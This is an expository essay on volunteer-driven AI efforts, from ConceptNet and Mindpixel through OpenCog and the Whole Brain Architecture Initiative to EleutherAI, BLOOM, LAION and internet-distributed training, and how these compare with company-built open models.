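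Each link began with a score of one. The score rose when somebody else independently entered the same fact, and users could also vote it up or down. The software ignored links with scores of zero or below when it looked for analogies. Most points came from repeated entries; for example, 101 people separately entered that dogs are a kind of animal. The software also looked for missing facts. If two concepts had many links in common, it asked users whether a fact about one was true of the other.

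Judges who examined a sample in 2002 rated three-quarters of the volunteers' statements largely true. Vanderwende (2005), in *Volunteers Created the Web*, asked whether the project needed volunteers for all of this. Her program searched existing text for sentences that take common knowledge for granted. From "The Ancient Egyptians knew that physical trauma could cause injury", for example, it extracted "physical trauma can cause injury". A judge scored 300 statements that the program had extracted from dictionaries, using a five-point scale. They averaged 4.83 for truth, compared with 4.28 for the volunteers' statements, but only 2.4 for generality, compared with 3.26. This is slight evidence, because there was only one judge and dictionaries are unusually reliable. But treating everyone who writes a web page as an unwitting volunteer was a good idea, and language models later learned from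 such pages on an enormous scale.

The facts proved useful in experimental software built by MIT researchers, where a wrong guess did little harm because the program only made suggestions, according to *Beating Common Sense*. ConceptNet, the network made from these facts, later drew on other sources and kept growing. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, put it at over 21 million links, of which 18.1 million came from Wiktionary, a dictionary that volunteers write for human readers. Combined with word statistics from ordinary text, it correctly answered 56.1% of a set of old SAT analogy questions, slightly below the average human test-taker.

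ConceptNet also supplied the raw material for *CommonsenseQA* (2018), a test of 12,247 questions. The best model of the time answered 55.9% correctly, and people scored dozens of points higher. Language models have since closed most of the gap on such tests. *TransOMCS* (2020) used about 207,000 ConceptNet links as examples for finding similar facts in a much larger collection of text.

Volunteers did not contribute enough facts for the original plan. In 2005 Singh had collected 750,000 and thought a system would need tens of millions. At the rate of the project's first years, collecting even ten million would have taken about sixty years.

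### A billion pixels

Chris McKinstry, who operated a telescope in Chile, launched the rival Mindpixel project in July 2000. He collected true-or-false items, such as whether fish have hair, and hoped to train a neural network on them. Kushner (2008) reports in *Like Minds* that McKinstry promised contributors 20 shares in his company for each submission. He thought roughly a billion submissions would be enough for a functioning digital brain.

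Mindpixel had stricter quality control than Open Mind. Before adding a statement, a contributor had to judge 20 that other people had written, and those who kept disagreeing with the majority lost their standing and eventually their access. Nearly fifty thousand people helped, and Mindpixel received about 1.5 million submissions. If the rule applied throughout, contributors also made some 30 million judgements. At 300,000 submissions a year, reaching a billion would have taken more than three thousand years.

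McKinstry found no commercial partners, so the shares were worth nothing, and they were an obstacle to merging the two projects. David Stork, who worked with Singh, thought people would not help Open Mind if doing so made somebody else rich.

In 2002 McKinstry sent Singh a paper on using language models to make sense of both collections. Singh replied that large datasets helped, but "we're still missing the right learning component". Singh was right about the methods of the time. McKinstry was roughly right that a neural network could pick up common sense from a very large collection of statements, though the networks that eventually did so learned from ordinary writing that nobody had checked.

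Mindpixel lost its free server in 2005, and its founder and Singh both died early the next year. Open Mind belonged to an MIT laboratory, so Singh's colleagues could continue it for another decade. Mindpixel had depended on its founder and ended when he died, although psychologists later used a few of its statements in an experiment on how people make decisions.

### OpenCog and the binoculars

Code is harder to contribute than facts, because a newcomer first has to learn how the program works. A volunteer who offers five hours a week for three months gives about 60 hours. If learning the system takes 40 of them, and an experienced developer spends another 15 answering questions and reviewing the work, the project has a net gain of about five hours. OpenCog faced this problem with a large, unfinished design. Google paid students to work on it for several summers, but a summer is a short time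 to learn such a system.

The Linux operating system shows that open-source code can grow very large. Its code has clear internal boundaries, users notice at once when something breaks, and companies employ most of the people who now write it. OpenCog had neither a finished product that companies needed nor an easy way to tell whether a change had made it more intelligent.

Vepstas (2019), one of OpenCog's original developers, compared AGI research to astronomy, where anyone can look at the sky through binoculars but important discoveries need something like the Hubble telescope. On the AGI mailing list, Matt Mahoney added that OpenCog's vision and program-learning components had never run on hardware powerful enough for anything beyond toy problems, and that developers had never integrated its shared store of knowledge with the rest. Vepstas replied that they were "on the same wavelength".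 Goertzel agreed that hardware mattered but thought Mahoney underrated what better algorithms could achieve.

Astronomy suggests a role for amateurs in AI. Amateur astronomers contribute a great deal by recording the brightness of variable stars, because there are far more of these stars than professionals have time to watch. This work is more like entering facts into an AI system than designing a mind. Volunteers can also borrow equipment, as some AI groups did with computing power after 2020.

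### Splitting a brain into parts

Japan's Whole Brain Architecture Initiative tries to give programmers the clear boundaries that OpenCog lacked. It aims to build a machine with roughly the same parts as the brain, connected in the same way. Yamakawa (2021) argues in *The whole brain architecture approach* that very few people understand neuroscience thoroughly and can also write the software, so the Initiative separates the two jobs. People who know the brain write down how it is wired and what they think each part computes. Programmers can then build from this description with little knowledge of neuroscience.

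One example is the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help to select actions. A wiring diagram shows which types of neuron connect to which, and a software diagram beside it, with matching labels, shows a system that learns from rewards. One group of neurons corresponds to the component that estimates how good each action is, and the dopamine signal from another group corresponds to the difference between the expected reward and the actual one. A programmer who knows this method of learning can write the components without reading papers about dopamine.

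But nobody knows what most parts of the brain compute. The Initiative's designers therefore take an ability, break it into smaller functions, and keep only arrangements that fit the known wiring. The result may fit the anatomy and still be wrong. Yamakawa also acknowledges that software built for one task tends to do badly at others, so somebody later has to merge different versions of the same brain region. Merging is the step that strangers can't divide among themselves, and it resembles the assembly step where earlier projects failed.

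*Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (2021) is one attempt to build a module this way, based on a brain region involved in memory and navigation. The work has attracted researchers more than hobbyists. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop* (2024) reports that over 100 people attended the online workshop in July 2024, and it invites researchers to submit more descriptions of brain regions. The Initiative was still active in spring 2026, when Yamakawa sent out *WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, a call for nominations, but it has not produced a complete working system.

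### Borrowing a telescope

OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020 but did not let anyone download it. Three groups of volunteers and part-time researchers then set out to make large models or datasets that anybody could use.

| Group | People | Source of computing | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, from July 2020 | A large online community with perhaps a few dozen regular contributors | Google's free programme for researchers, then the cloud company CoreWeave | A text dataset called the Pile; GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 2021); GPT-NeoX-20B (20 billion, 2022) |
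| BigScience, 2021–2022 | Over 1,000 researchers, mostly part-time | A French public supercomputer, through a grant worth about €3 million | BLOOM (176 billion parameters, 2022) |
| LAION, from 2021 | A small core, with thousands of helpers on some projects | Volunteers' own computers, a German public supercomputer and the company Stability AI | LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion captioned images; open image-recognition models |

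EleutherAI began as a chat group and wanted to match GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. It never got enough chips, so its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, was about a ninth of that size. The model was still among the largest language models that anyone could freely download when it came out.

BigScience, which Hugging Face coordinated, built BLOOM, a model that matched GPT-3 in size. BLOOM trained on 384 chips for about four months and learned 46 human languages. If the project's thousand participants averaged two hours a week for a year, they gave about 50 person-years. The month training started, DeepMind published evidence that models of this kind should be smaller and train on far more text. DeepMind's rule calls for about 20 words or word fragments of training text per parameter, and BLOOM was trained on about two. Companies had made the same mistake but could train again, while BigScience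 had a single grant of computer time. Within a year Meta had released much smaller models that did better on most English tests.

LAION's dataset had the widest influence. Its volunteers searched a public archive of the web for images with captions, and software kept the pairs that seemed to match. The work was easy to split among many computers because each could process its own batch of pages. Stability AI and its partners trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on part of the dataset. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found links to more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in the dataset. Automatic filters, the only practical check on billions of items, had missed them. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version eight months later.

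LAION also ran Open Assistant, in which over 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated example conversations for training chatbots. They produced about 161,000 messages in 35 languages. The work was much the same as Open Mind's, but by 2023 there was a learning method that could use what the volunteers produced.

### Donated and rented computers

Volunteers' computers are useful for work that can be split into independent parts. After DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, volunteers built an open version called Leela Chess Zero. Thousands of home computers played the practice games, which do not depend on one another, and sent them to a central server for training. In 2019 Leela beat Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program, in the final of a leading computer chess tournament.

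Machines that train a large language model together have to keep combining their results. For a model with 10 billion parameters, each machine may have to send 40 gigabytes at every step. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need more than four hours per step, and a run can have tens of thousands of steps. If each machine instead trains alone for 100 steps before sharing, and sends each number in 8 bits rather than 32, the average upload time falls 400-fold, to 40 seconds per step.

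The start-up Prime Intellect used these two savings in 2024 to train a model of that size across three continents. However, each site had an eight-H100 server, which few households own. In March 2026 Covenant AI announced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on machines whose owners could join without permission. Training on 1.1 trillion word fragments, at six operations per parameter per fragment, took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is slightly more than BLOOM used on a supercomputer four years earlier, and about a thousandth of what Grok 4 used.

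In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of this kind had been growing about twentyfold a year, while the largest runs overall grew about fivefold. If both trends continued, a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. The smaller runs are unlikely to keep growing that fast, because a small project can grow twentyfold by adding a few dozen servers, but a large one would need tens of thousands of chips that their owners could rent out elsewhere. Covenant's participants already earned cryptocurrency for their work, so these projects are becoming a way of renting computers rather than a form of volunteering.

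### How far behind are open models?

Nearly all the strong open-weight models come from companies. Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one index, gave Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in September 2026. The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro and listed two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, at 45 and 44. This 12-point gap can't be converted directly into months. Epoch AI, using its own index, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, but that estimate is a year old.

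The gap is therefore weak evidence of what volunteers can build from nothing. It matters to volunteers because they can adapt a company's model, which costs far less than training one. But they then depend on the company to keep releasing models, and most companies don't publish the training data, so outsiders can't repeat or fully examine the work.

### Why the groups didn't keep pace

Every volunteer group that trained large models relied on donated computing, and the donors could decide how much to give and when to stop. Stability AI, which had supported both LAION and EleutherAI, was in serious financial trouble by early 2024. In 2023, LAION petitioned governments to build a public facility with about 100,000 chips.

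People left too, often because the project had made them employable. Connor Leahy and Sid Black, two of EleutherAI's founders, started the AI safety company Conjecture in 2022, and Leo Gao, who had led work on the Pile, joined OpenAI. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute with paid staff in 2023. Through such departures a community loses its most experienced members, but they stay in the field, which some of them might never have entered otherwise.

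Large groups also have to agree on decisions. BigScience divided its thousand participants into working groups on subjects such as data, ethics and model design, but a small engineering team, much of it from Hugging Face, did most of the work of running the training. The other participants helped most with work that was easy to divide, such as finding good text in languages they spoke.

### What volunteers did better

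In 2022, companies concentrated on English and a few other profitable languages, while BLOOM covered 46 languages, including many that commercial developers had neglected. Open Mind had earlier shown the same advantage in Portuguese, with its Brazilian sister project collecting over 160,000 statements within about two years. Havasi and colleagues found that the Brazilian contributors agreed with one another more often than the English-speaking ones did, and suspected that this was because the Brazilian contributors could only fill in frames.

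Volunteers also built tools that companies had little reason to give away. EleutherAI wrote a free program that runs many published tests the same way on any language model, and Hugging Face used it for a public ranking of open models. In 2023 EleutherAI also released Pythia, a set of 16 models with 154 copies of each, saved at different points in training. Researchers can use the copies to see when a model memorises a passage or acquires a skill. The leading companies don't publish such copies of their models.
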